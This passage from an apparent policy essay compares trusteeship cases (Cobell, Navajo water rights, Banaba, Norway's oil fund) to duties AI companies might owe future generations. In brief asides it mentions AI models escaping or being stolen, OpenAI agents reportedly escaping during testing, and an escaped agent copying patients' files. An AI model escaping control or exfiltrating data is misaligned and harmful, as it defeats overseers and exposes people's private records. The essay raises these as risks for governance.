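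The plaintiffs would also need evidence of the risk before the harm occurred. American courts have sometimes let people sue over small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, because the rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 chance of developing skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two or more would probably get the disease. If a new AI model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be 20 times as high.

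Proving that number would be difficult. Scientists can estimate cancers from ozone loss because they have studied many people exposed to ultraviolet light, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. Even METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Respectable experts would probably give a judge estimates that differed a thousandfold. By contrast, Montana did not contest the science on appeal.

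Some courts would also require the danger to be close. Marvic Leonen, a justice of the Philippine Supreme Court, argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (2015) that the country's special court order for environmental threats could not stop a power plant that had not been built yet. His reading makes sense for a plant, which takes years to build and can be challenged along the way. A similar rule for AI might prevent anyone from suing until a company had finished training a dangerous model, which could escape or be stolen soon afterward. Montana's court, by contrast, reads its state's constitution as letting people sue before environmental damage occurs. A commissioner would need less proof than either court, because evidence too weak to justify an injunction can still be enough to recommend a precaution.

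Finally, the plaintiffs would have to ask for an order that a court could supervise. An order to "make AI safe for future generations" would fail for the same reason as the plan in Juliana. Even a court willing to issue such an order might regret it. In 2008 the Philippine Supreme Court ordered government agencies to clean up Manila Bay and kept control of the case to make sure they did. Twelve years later, in *Concurring Opinion*, Leonen (2020) urged his colleagues to stop supervising the cleanup and leave that to the executive.

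It would be much easier to check compliance with an order that barred a company from releasing a model until an independent evaluator had tested it and published the results. But the company could obey the order and still release the model after alarming results, just as Montana can approve a coal mine after reviewing its emissions. To prevent that, a legislature would have to set a limit on risk, which a court could then enforce without having to invent one itself.

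A successful suit would bind only the defendant, so an AI company or its government would probably repeat Montana's argument that others would carry on regardless. McGrath's reply about the bridge is weaker here. Burning less coal in Montana does not make anyone else's coal more harmful, but delaying only a careful AI developer might help a reckless one, as Anthropic argued about pausing alone. A suit won on behalf of people born in 2080 could therefore leave them worse off. Their representative would have to show that this was unlikely, or seek an order that also applied to the defendant's rivals.

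## The United States as trustee for Native Americans

The Native Americans who sued the federal government in 1996 had advantages that people who will be born in 2080 lack today. They were alive, they had lawyers, and a judge let them sue as a class. Congress had also passed a statute ordering the government, as their trustee, to account for their money. They still settled after thirteen years in court without having received a full accounting.

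### How the government became trustee

In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, or Dawes Act. It let the government break up reservations and assign parcels of up to 160 acres to individual tribe members. Congress wanted to weaken the tribes and turn their members into farmers like the white settlers. Judge James Robertson wrote in 2008 that the government pursued this policy "without so much as the pretense of tribal consent." The government also opened some reservation land to settlers, and the tribes lost millions of acres.

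The new owners did not control their parcels. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Crime of Century*, the law treated them as incapable of real ownership, so the government held each parcel in trust, at first for 25 years. Officials could lease out the land and pay the income into an Individual Indian Money account in the owner's name. In 1934 Congress stopped the creation of new parcels but extended the existing trusts indefinitely. The owners still can't sell or lease their land without the government's consent.

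Unlike Nora, who owned the building she gave Paul, Congress wrote the terms of a trust over other people's land and made its own government the trustee.

Inheritance then split ownership of the parcels into tiny shares. Suppose a 160-acre parcel has one owner, and in each generation every owner leaves their share to four children. After five generations the parcel has 1,024 owners. If a rancher rents it for $3,200 a year, each owner earns about $3. The government usually waits until an account holds $15 before paying out, so each owner gets a check roughly every five years. Some real parcels have thousands of owners.

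The government also holds property in trust for whole tribes, often under treaties that the tribes were in no position to refuse. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts how the army burned the Navajos' fields and homes in the 1860s and marched them hundreds of miles to a barren camp, where 2,000 died in four years. The Navajos were still captives there when they signed the 1868 treaty that let them return to part of their homeland. The United States now holds some of their water rights in trust.

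### An accounting without records

Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued in June 1996 with several other account holders. At first, they asked only for an accounting and their legal costs. They relied on a 1994 statute that required the Interior Department to "account for the daily and annual balance of all funds" in the accounts. The court put the class at more than 300,000 people, while JURIST's *Obama administration announces $3.4 billion Indian Trust settlement* (2009) put it at about 500,000.

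Robertson, the second judge to run the case, found that nobody had ever done a real accounting of the trust. Twelve regional offices had kept their books differently, and a contractor called them "twelve islands of information without a ferry in between." Under the government's ordinary rules for old records, archivists destroyed most trust documents after six years, and the Interior Department did not tell them to stop until 1995. The Treasury destroyed cashed checks. Until about 2005 the department relied on what Robertson called "something like an honor system" and had no way to detect when a tenant had failed to pay.

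None of this proves that anyone stole the money, but the government had thrown away much of the evidence of where it went.

The first judge, Royce Lamberth, tried to force the government to cooperate. In February 1999 he held Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt and Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin in contempt and fined them because their departments had not handed over records (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Cabinet members held in contempt over failure to disclose records*, 1999). That December he ruled that the government was in breach of trust, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001. In September 2002 he held the next interior secretary, Gale Norton, and her assistant secretary, Neal McCaleb, in contempt. The charges included failing to start the accounting he had ordered, according to a Department of Justice filing (2003).

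The D.C. Circuit (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the findings against Norton and McCaleb. It held that Norton had not defrauded the court and that Lamberth had not specified what McCaleb had done wrong. McCaleb told Indian Country Today that five of the counts concerned events before he took office. His objection was fair, and it shows how hard it is to hold a long-lived institution to account through the people running it at the time. The lawsuit changed its name three times as interior secretaries changed.

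The appeals court also ruled that Lamberth could not keep his own monitor inside the department over the government's objection, because a judge may not take over the work of an executive agency.

### How complete the account had to be

In 2002 the Interior Department told Congress that checking every transaction would cost about $2.4 billion. It had already tried a similar check, costing about $20 million, on 37 accounts belonging to the named plaintiffs and their predecessors. Accountants reviewed 12,617 transactions and found supporting documents for 86 percent of them. The documented transactions totaled about $1.12 million. When they compared most of the plaintiffs' leases with the ledgers, the accountants found only $32.04 in unexplained differences.

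The department concluded that errors were few and small. That was reassuring about the 37 accounts, but the accountants usually didn't check whether money that left an account had reached its owner.

In 2003 the department proposed a cheaper plan, costing $335 million over five years. For the years since 1985, it would check every transaction over $5,000, a tenth of those between $500 and $5,000, and about three in a thousand of those below $500. The lowest group contained about 25 million transactions, and checking one would cost more than the average transaction was worth.

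A sample can show how often the government made mistakes, but not whether it made one in a particular person's account. If 1 percent of the sampled payments were wrong, a woman who had received 100 payments would learn that perhaps one of hers was wrong, but not which one or by how much. Lamberth therefore banned sampling and ordered the government to account for all the money since 1887. The cost of this accounting rose to more than $10 billion.

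Congress responded by suspending the duty to do any historical accounting until the end of 2004, unless it first defined that duty more precisely. The appeals court threw out Lamberth's order, he reissued it in 2005, and the appeals court threw it out again. The judges noted that a complete accounting might take two hundred years. In 2006 they had the case moved to a different judge, and it went to Robertson.

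In January 2008 Robertson ruled that an adequate accounting was impossible because Congress would never provide enough money for it. He then asked how much the government should pay back.

| Estimate | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' claim | About $47 billion | $3.6 billion in missing money, plus what the government allegedly saved by not having to borrow it |
| Government's central estimate | $159.9 million | A statistical model that filled in the years without records |
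| Robertson's award | $455.6 million | The top of the model's 99 percent confidence range |
| Settlement fund for account holders | $1.4 billion | Negotiation |

The plaintiffs treated the government's figures for money received as admissions, but accepted only cashed checks and electronic payments as proof that it had paid anything out. Robertson thought this made the shortfall look far too large. Their model also counted Osage oil money that had never passed through the accounts. He calculated that compound interest had turned $660,000 of that money, from the trust's first three years, into a $44 million claim.

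The government's model was so uncertain that the true shortfall could have been zero. In an ordinary lawsuit, this would have helped the defendant. But Robertson resolved the doubts against the government, as a judge would against Paul if his records were missing. He awarded the highest figure in the range, so the government's uncertainty about its own accounts increased the amount it owed.

The judge could not also compensate the owners for the loss of the records. The government can be sued only where it has agreed to be, and in his court it had agreed to suits for the return of money it was wrongly withholding, but not to suits for damages.

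The appeals court reversed him in July 2009. In *Cobell v. Salazar*, Chief Judge David Sentelle (2009) objected that without an accounting nobody could know who was owed what, so each person would get "a government check in an arbitrary amount." He told the department to produce the best accounting it could "with the money that Congress is willing to appropriate." The department could leave out accounts that had closed before the 1994 statute, even if the owners' heirs wanted to know what had happened to the money.

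Sentelle had good reason to worry about cost, since taxpayers would have spent billions of dollars to recover millions. But his solution let Congress set the budget for an investigation of its own government, so it could give the accountants less money if it feared what they might find.

### The settlement

The two sides announced a $3.4 billion settlement in December 2009. A $1.4 billion fund covered the accounting claims and, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, possible claims that earlier officials had mismanaged the property. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. settles Indian trust account lawsuit* reported that each account holder would receive $1,000 in cash. The other $2 billion was for buying small shares of land from willing owners and recombining them.

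Congress authorized the deal a year later, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* explains. Cobell died in October 2011, before the deal became final. According to Agri-Pulse's *Interior Secretary Salazar announces final steps on Cobell settlement* (2012), it became final on November 24, 2012, and by then the division was $1.5 billion for class members and $1.9 billion for land.

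The original $1.4 billion was about three times Robertson's award and 3 percent of what the plaintiffs had claimed. It is hard to judge whether that was generous or stingy, because the money also settled mismanagement claims that neither figure covered. The accounting might have answered the question, but the plaintiffs gave it up in the settlement. The larger part of the deal paid people for land they still owned, so it did not compensate them for past losses.

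The plaintiffs had standing, lawyers and a statute, which enabled them to win the main rulings on whether the government had broken its duty. But they lost most of the rulings on remedies. Even with those legal resources, they could not recover destroyed records, make Congress pay for an audit or have a judge run a federal department.

The case did improve how the government manages the trust. Since 2000 the government has sent account holders quarterly statements. By the end of 2007 it had gathered more than 165,000 boxes of Native American records in a former limestone mine in Kansas. Robertson thought the trust had become much more reliable. That helps today's account holders, but not those who died during the case.

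### The Supreme Court narrows the duty

Cobell at least had a statute that ordered an accounting. In *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court made clear how much a tribe needs such a statute.

The Jicarilla Apache Nation has a 900,000-acre reservation in New Mexico, where the government develops the natural resources and holds the proceeds. The tribe sued over how the government had managed its funds and asked to see the legal advice officials had received. A private trustee usually has to show beneficiaries any legal advice about running the trust, because the advice is meant to benefit them. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that this rule did not apply to the government, as SCOTUSblog's *The unique trust relationship between the U.S. and Indian Tribes* explains. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the analogy with a private trustee "cannot be taken too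 far," according to Courthouse News Service. The government owes a tribe only the duties it has expressly accepted.

The Navajo Nation lost for a similar reason in 2023. Its members each use about seven gallons of water a day at home, less than a tenth of the American average. The tribe wanted the government to assess its water needs and plan how to meet them. Five justices held that the treaty of 1868 did not require this. Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that the treaty listed other duties, such as building a chapel and supplying seeds for three years. The government's control over the Colorado River made no difference, because its liability "cannot be premised on control alone."

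Gorsuch and three other justices thought the tribe was asking for something more modest. Everyone agreed that the government held some water rights for the Navajos, but nobody had worked out how much water. In his view, a trustee must be able to tell beneficiaries what it holds for them. When states were dividing the river in 1961, the Navajos asked to speak for themselves in court. The government opposed them because it was already representing several tribes, but it admitted that nobody had submitted evidence of the Navajos' claim to the main river.

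The dissent seems right about the duty to account, which is of little use if beneficiaries must first prove what they own. Kavanaugh worried that judges would end up dividing scarce water among tribes, cities and farms, which he thought was Congress's job. But a court could have ordered the government to measure the Navajos' rights without deciding how much water anyone else should get.

Tribes can still win when a law gives the government detailed control of a particular asset. The court has allowed claims for damages over badly managed forests and neglected buildings.

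### A trust that no court would enforce

British law had already given governments a similar way out. In 1900, mining companies began digging phosphate on Banaba, a small Pacific island then called Ocean Island. The governments of Britain, Australia and New Zealand later took over the business and supplied cheap fertilizer to farmers. When the islanders refused to give up more land, a colonial official took it compulsorily and in 1931 set the royalty himself, while working for a government that stood to gain from a low one. Most of the islanders ended up on an island in Fiji and eventually sued for breach of trust.

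In *Tito v. Waddell (No. 2)* (1977), Sir Robert Megarry, an English judge, distinguished two meanings of "trust." Courts enforce a trust in the lower sense, which is the ordinary kind, but not a "trust in the higher sense," which is a government's duty to look after people. He held that Britain's duty to the Banabans was a trust in the higher sense. He criticized how officials had treated them and formally drew the matter to the government's attention, but he could not order it to pay for a breach of trust.

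Justice Clarence Thomas made much the same distinction in the Navajo case. He wrote that people may trust a government to do the right thing even if it is not a trustee in the legal sense. Both judges reasonably wanted to keep courts out of politics. But a government can use the language of trusteeship to justify its power and then, when the people under that power complain, say it never meant the term in its legal sense.

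### Whether trusteeship is a form of domination

Many critics of colonial rule would say that stricter duties for the trustee would not have fixed the problem, because the trusteeship itself was unjust. We appoint trustees and guardians for children because children can't manage their own affairs. A government that appoints itself trustee for adults has to claim that they can't either, and can then use that claim to take decisions away from them.

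General James Carleton, who planned the Navajos' removal, expected captivity to teach them "the art of peace" and make them "a happy and contented people." He also noted that their country was said to be rich in precious metals. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations put former German and Ottoman territories under foreign rule as "a sacred trust of civilisation," because their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves." The victors of the First World War became the trustees and had a large say in when the trust would end.

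A trustee's good behavior does not fully answer the objection. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are dominated when someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person is kind and never does. An allottee with an honest trustee and accurate accounts would still need an official's permission to rent out her own field.

Defenders of trusteeship reply that the solution is to make its duties enforceable. Carleton's captives suffered because he had power over them and owed them no duty that a court would enforce. Once the government has power over people, calling it a trustee gives them grounds to sue, as Cobell did. Some legal theorists go further and argue that all public authority is a trust with real duties.

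They are right that a duty is better than none, but the American record shows that the idea of a trust can also enlarge the trustee's power. Thomas noted that the Supreme Court had used the "trust relationship" to support Congress's very broad authority over tribes, which Congress had used to eliminate tribal rights. A trust serves its beneficiary poorly when courts read the trustee's duty narrowly and its power broadly.

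Ending the trust can also do harm. In the 1950s and 1960s Congress "terminated" its relationship with more than a hundred tribes, many of which lost land and services. The Menominee of Wisconsin, who had chosen neither the trust nor its termination, campaigned to restore the relationship and succeeded in 1973. A better model is a 2012 law that lets a tribe write its own leasing rules and, once the government has approved them, lease its trust land without asking permission each time. Each tribe decides whether to use the law, and the land stays protected.

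### What AI controllers could learn

OpenAI's charter seems to use "fiduciary duty" in something like Megarry's higher sense, and courts are unlikely to read more into it just because the company has great power over people's lives. The American cases are an imperfect guide, since they rest partly on judges' reluctance to give orders to the other branches of government. A legislature could impose duties on an AI company, and make it pay damages, much more easily than judges could impose them on Congress, though someone would have to write those duties down.

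AI companies can't ask eight billion people for consent, but they can avoid treating stewardship as a reason to have more power. A company treats it that way if it argues that it should build superintelligence first because it cares more about humanity than its rivals do. The argument may be sincere, and even correct, but Carleton was probably sincere too. Appointing outside guardians, as Anthropic has done, does not provide humanity's consent if the guardians then choose their own successors.

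Keeping records is easier. The government lost much of its evidence through a routine six-year rule, and an AI company could do the same by automatically deleting its agents' logs to save on storage. The company should decide what to keep before anyone sues, and give copies to an outsider. Lawmakers could also adopt Robertson's rule about doubt. If a company's logs can't show whether an escaped agent copied 1,000 patients' files or 50,000, the company should pay as if it had copied 50,000. This rule would give companies a strong reason to keep good logs. A company also should not be able to set the budget for investigating itself, as Congress could.

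The hardest problem may be giving people a way to leave. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can cancel a subscription, but not if her bank, her hospital and her government all depend on the same model. Someone else would then manage her interests, rather as the government managed an allottee's, and she would have no practical way to take them back. Customers' rights to switch providers would help, and so would a time limit on any special powers that a government gives an AI company. But Congress extended the Dawes Act's 25-year time limit, so somebody other than the trustee has to decide whether the trust continues.

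## Norway's oil fund and fairness between generations

Norway's government publishes the value of the money it holds for its people, whereas the United States never worked out how much it should have been holding for Native American account holders. Norway's oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, was worth 22,683 billion kroner on June 30, 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. That is about $2.4 trillion, or more than $400,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The fund is meant to benefit future Norwegians as much as living ones, and Norway limits yearly spending for that reason.

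### Where the money comes from and who looks after it

Norway taxes oil companies heavily, owns stakes in many oil and gas fields and collects dividends from Equinor, an energy company it majority-owns. All this income, after costs, goes into the fund, which invests it abroad. The fund owns shares in about 7,100 companies and on average 1.5 percent of every listed company in the world, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value*. Norway can sell its oil only once, so without the fund the people alive while the oil lasted could have spent nearly all the proceeds.

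The fund belongs to the Norwegian people, represented by the government and parliament. The finance ministry is formally responsible for it and sets the investment strategy. Parliament endorses the most important choices, such as keeping about 70 percent of the money in shares. An arm of Norges Bank, the central bank, picks the investments without taking instructions from the ministry on individual companies. A supervisory council elected by parliament oversees the bank and chooses its outside auditor, while Norway's Auditor General audits the ministry.

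The fund's managers publish its value, its holdings, its results and how they vote at shareholders' meetings. Norges Bank also publishes which companies it has excluded on ethical grounds and why. The bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, answered to parliament's finance committee at a hearing in May 2026. The *Executive summary* of the Norwegian government's 2026 report on the fund accepts some secrecy where openness would cost the fund money. That is reasonable, since the fund would pay more for its investments if it announced its purchases in advance.

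### The 3 percent rule

Since 2001, Norwegian governments have followed a guideline that links spending from the fund to its expected real return, or return after inflation. If the fund starts the year with 100 kroner and earns 5 while prices rise by 2 percent, it needs 102 kroner to buy what 100 bought before. The government can therefore spend 3 kroner and still leave the next generation a fund with the same buying power.

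The guideline assumed a real return of 4 percent until 2017, when the government lowered the figure to 3 percent. The government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* estimates that spending 2.7 percent of the fund in normal years would average out at 3 percent over time, because governments need to spend more in recessions.

Governments have mostly kept to the guideline. They exceeded it in several early years, when the fund was small, and again in 2020 because of the pandemic. They spent 2.6 percent of the fund in both 2024 and 2025, and expect to spend 2.7 percent in 2026. The 2027 budget proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7 percent (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion kroner (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026), which barely changes the percentage.

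A voter can check that percentage with a calculator, but it depends on estimates by the ministry that wants to spend the money. The ministry forecasts the fund's return and adjusts the spending figure for booms, slumps and unusual tax receipts. For 2026 it originally planned to take 452 billion kroner out of the fund but counted its spending as 579 billion, mainly because a change in tax collection had temporarily raised revenue. This adjustment made the limit stricter. An advisory council also reviews the budget each year and checks whether fiscal policy follows the rules, as Moja Norwegia's *Experts Criticize Norway's Budget. They Calculate How to Save 40 Billion Kroner* describes.

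The rule has so far been cautious. The fund earned 4.3 percent a year after inflation and costs from 1998 to 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. If the fund kept earning that much and governments spent 3 percent of it each year, it would more than triple in real terms over a century, even with no new oil revenue.

But because the fund has grown quickly, governments have been able to spend much more while withdrawing a steady percentage of it. Between 2024 and the original 2026 budget, yearly spending from the fund rose from 410 billion to 579 billion kroner, and the fund's share of the government's budget rose from 21.5 to 26.8 percent. If the fund then lost 30 percent of its value, keeping withdrawals at 2.7 percent of the fund would mean cutting about 180 billion kroner a year, roughly 8 percent of the budget. The guideline lets governments spread such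 a cut over several years. This protects hospitals and schools from a sudden shock, but the current generation spends more than its share until the cuts are complete.

### Norwegians and everyone else

The fund's ethical rules concern people who will never own any of it. Under guidelines dating from 2004, an independent Council on Ethics could recommend excluding companies for products such as tobacco or nuclear weapons, or for conduct such as contributing to serious human rights abuses. According to NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, has described two equally important ethical aims: earning returns for current and future generations, and not investing in companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms.

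Those aims conflicted in August 2025, when the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar over the use of the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. The United States publicly expressed concern. Stoltenberg feared that the same reasoning would force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reported that up to $230 billion in holdings was at risk.

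On November 4 parliament voted 85 to 17 for a review of the rules. Three days later the ministry replaced them with temporary ones. According to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norway, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, the council still looks for companies that violate the guidelines and reports them to Norges Bank, but the bank can't currently exclude any company on ethical grounds.

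The $230 billion figure greatly overstates the cost of the old rules, because the fund would have received money for its shares and could have bought others. If those had earned one percentage point less each year, the loss would have been $2.3 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of the fund. Stoltenberg's better argument was the risk of American retaliation, because slightly more than half of the index the fund follows is in the United States.

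In a report on October 15, 2026, a government committee proposed changes to how the fund handles ethics. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) says the council would still assess companies but would stop recommending what to do about them. Norges Bank would decide, and would normally try to change a company's behavior before excluding it. The fund could also invest in nuclear weapons makers based in Norway's nuclear-armed allies. Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) says the committee would let economic considerations override ethical ones. Amnesty International thinks the changes would be the worst setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in 20 years. The government will consult the public before it makes a proposal.

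Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party welcomed the idea of letting the fund buy shares in the weapons makers. He told Norway's News in English (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026) that the fund exists to secure "the welfare of our children and grandchildren," not to serve foreign policy. Fawzi Warsame, who leads the Labour Party's youth wing, objected that "we can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity."

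Limi's argument is stronger for a family trust than for the oil fund. Paul can't give up Daniel's income to help strangers unless Nora's terms allow it. But parliament represents the fund's owners, so it can decide that they don't want to profit from certain harms. It could reasonably assume that Norwegians born in 2080 would feel the same way. A fiduciary for humanity would have less choice, because its beneficiaries would include a family whose house had been bulldozed. It would have to weigh their loss directly against other people's gains.

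### Why later generations might deserve less

Giving each generation the same amount isn't obviously fair, even among Norwegians. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich. A government that refuses a pensioner a hip operation to preserve the fund is taking from her to give to someone much better off.

Economists usually analyze this choice with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" in 1928. The discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year that people must wait for it:

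**discount rate = pure time preference + (inequality aversion × growth)**

Pure time preference is how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later. Growth is how fast people get richer. Inequality aversion is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If it is 1, an extra $1,000 does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

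At a rate of 2 percent, a benefit 100 years away counts for 1 ÷ 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 0.14 of the same benefit today.

| Pure time preference | Inequality aversion | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of 1 unit in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 0% | 1 | 2% | 2% | 0.14 |
| 0% | 2 | 2% | 4% | 0.02 |
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 4% | 0.02 |
| 0% | 1 | −1% | −1% | 2.7 |

The table shows two ways to reach a 4 percent discount rate, and a fiduciary could defend only one. If the whole rate comes from growth, the fiduciary treats people who live later the same as equally rich people today. If half of it comes from pure time preference, the fiduciary also gives people less weight because they were born later, which is hard to square with a duty of impartiality. Ramsey thought discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible."

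Daniel's impatience doesn't entitle Paul to give Daniel's children less. Some economists reply that a government should respect the impatience people show when they save and borrow, but that is a good argument only for letting Daniel spend his own money as he likes.

The best reason to give future people's welfare slightly less weight is that those people may never exist. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year for this reason, which implies almost a 10 percent chance that humanity will die out within a century. Norway's finance minister could use this argument, since he has little control over the risk. It would not work for an AI company whose own models might cause the extinction, because the company would then owe less to the future the more recklessly it behaved.

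The growth term in the discount rate also has to be an honest forecast. If a fiduciary expects people to get poorer, the rate becomes negative and benefits to future people count for more than benefits to us. Anyone whose inequality aversion leads them to spend more now, because an extra dollar would mean less to richer future generations, should also want to spend it on today's poor, few of whom live in Norway. Norway's fund serves Norwegians, but a fiduciary for humanity would have to send money to Malawi before it raised Norwegian pensions.

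Saved money also grows, and at a real return of 3 percent, $1 becomes about $19 in a century. Discounted at 2 percent a year, that $19 is worth $2.65 today, so saving the dollar does more good than spending it. At 4 percent it is worth only 38 cents, and spending does more good. Reasonable people disagree about whether inequality aversion is closer to 1 or 2, so a government that could choose its own value could justify spending almost any amount. Norway's rule may be unfair to living people if their descendants turn out to be very rich, but the public can tell when a government breaks it.

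### How fast the OpenAI Foundation should spend

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, faces the same choice, with humanity as its beneficiary. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion in September 2026. Under a 3 percent rule, the Foundation would spend about $6 billion a year and could in principle go on forever. If it spent everything over ten years, it could spend about $20 billion a year, not counting returns.

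Norway's rule doesn't fit the Foundation very well. Norway spreads its money over thousands of companies and normally may not own more than 10 percent of any of them, while the Foundation's wealth is mostly stock in one company. Nobody can be confident that this stock will return 3 percent a year. The stock will also probably be worth most if AI makes the world much richer, which is when an extra dollar would do the least good. Both are reasons to sell some of the stock and spend the money sooner.

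The larger question is whether the next few years are unusually dangerous. At a 3 percent return, a dollar saved for 30 years grows to about $2.43. If a dollar does as much good in 2056 as it does today, the Foundation should wait, because it will have 2.4 times as many. But suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in the next ten years and, if it doesn't, the danger will mostly have passed. Money saved for after a catastrophe might help nobody, and a dollar spent on safety now might do ten times as much good as one spent in 2056. Spending the money now would then do about four times as much good as waiting, even after counting the investment returns.

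People who want to spend money now have a motive to believe that their own time is special, and anyone who spent $20 billion a year on AI safety might well waste much of it. But OpenAI itself warns about superintelligence, and its agents have already escaped during testing. A foundation that takes those warnings seriously can't plan as though this decade were like any other.

The OpenAI Foundation could spend faster on some programs than on others. Its three initial programs are curing diseases, making society more resilient to AI, and supporting civil society. If it spent half its stake over ten years, mostly on resilience, and applied a 3 percent rule to the other half, it would have about $13 billion a year for the first decade and $3 billion a year afterward. It should publish whichever plan it chooses, along with its reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether any later change serves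 humanity or the foundation's own convenience.

### A rule that parliament can change

Norway's spending guideline isn't in its constitution. When the government lowered the rate in 2017, the change favored future generations but cost living voters little. Governments already rarely spent more than 3 percent, according to The Nordic Page's *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (2016). Raising the rate would be more tempting, because a 4 percent guideline would let today's government spend about 227 billion kroner more each year than a 3 percent one.

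Parliament can also act fast. It voted to review the ethical rules 12 days after Stoltenberg told it they needed a review. In 2025, seven civil society groups brought together 56 people in the Citizens Assembly for Norway's Future to advise on using the country's wealth for the world and for later generations. The groups promised to accept the assembly's recommendations, but parliament is free to ignore them.

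The spending limit has lasted because most parties support it and the public would notice if a government abandoned it. If voters stopped caring, a majority in parliament could spend the fund down, and the unborn Norwegians who would have inherited it could not vote against that.

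## The theory that states are fiduciaries of humanity

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke described a legislature's authority as "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends." If legislators used it for other ends, the people could take it back, and they would judge for themselves whether a breach of trust had occurred. Norway's parliament, for example, could legally spend the country's oil fund within a few years, but Locke might have called that a breach. The idea was already ancient when Locke wrote. *Fiduciary Government*, by Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues, quotes Cicero, who thought that a ruler, like a trustee, must act for the benefit of the people in his care.

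Locke also believed that a government needed its people's consent, and he counted traveling on a country's roads as a form of consent. David Hume disagreed, arguing in 1748 that a man who wakes up on a ship at sea doesn't accept the captain's authority by not jumping overboard.

Two law professors, Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, tried to keep Locke's idea that government is a trust without basing it on consent. Their *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) is the best-known modern version of the fiduciary theory of the state, the view that public authority is legitimate only as power held in trust for those subject to it. They compare the state to the parent of a young child. The child did not choose her parents, but they still may not spend her inheritance on themselves.

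### Power over people who never agreed to it

Two years after the book, Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018), in *The Internal Morality of International Law*, restated the argument. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People are equals, so nobody may dictate terms to anybody else, even if the person giving the orders is reasonable and means well.
2. Without a government, people can't avoid doing so. If two neighbors disagree about a boundary, the stronger one decides.
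3. A government can settle the dispute by applying the same law to both neighbors. But it now has power over both of them and could abuse it.
4. Its power is therefore legitimate only if it uses that power on behalf of everyone subject to it.

A government can act on behalf of everyone without giving everyone what they want, as long as people could understand its policies as carried out in the name of even the people who lose by them. For example, a compulsory health warning on cigarette packets limits tobacco companies' freedom of expression, but a government can defend it publicly to anyone, including the companies' owners. By contrast, no government can torture a prisoner in the prisoner's own name. Criddle and Fox-Decent use this difference to explain why the bans on torture and genocide allow no exceptions.

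They also derive more familiar duties from the theory. Officials must resist corruption, treat like cases alike and give due regard to people's legitimate interests, which roughly correspond to the duties of loyalty, impartiality and care. Nora appoints the trustee in a family trust, while in this theory international law appoints the state by recognizing its power over a territory on condition that it governs for the people there.

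### From citizens to everyone else

In the argument so far, a state owes duties only to people under its power, who can include foreigners, such as a terrorism suspect it detains abroad. To extend the state's duties to humanity as a whole, Criddle and Fox-Decent consider how international law divides up the earth. The law gives nearly all the habitable land to about 200 states, each of which can exclude outsiders. Suppose a woman flees persecution and every state turns her away. "Her very existence would constitute a trespass wherever she happened to be," they write, and nobody could claim to have divided the earth that way on her behalf. They conclude that states hold the land jointly as stewards for humanity, and may not send refugees back to their persecutors.

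This ingenious argument barely applies to people who stay at home and suffer from what another country does. The Israeli law professor Eyal Benvenisti started with them. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he wrote that sovereignty used to be like owning a large estate surrounded by rivers or deserts, but is now more like owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise, where a family that knocks down its own kitchen wall may bring down the neighbors' ceiling. In an earlier essay, Benvenisti (2011) argued that governments must consider such effects on outsiders even when no treaty requires it.

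Benvenisti asked fairly little of governments. They should let affected foreigners speak, weigh what they say and explain the decision. They may still favor their own citizens, but they shouldn't refuse a change that would spare foreigners serious harm with almost no loss to their own people. Benvenisti knew that empires had used "humanity" as an excuse to take over other countries. As Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) explains, his theory requires a powerful state to hear foreigners when it makes decisions, but gives it no right to interfere in their countries.

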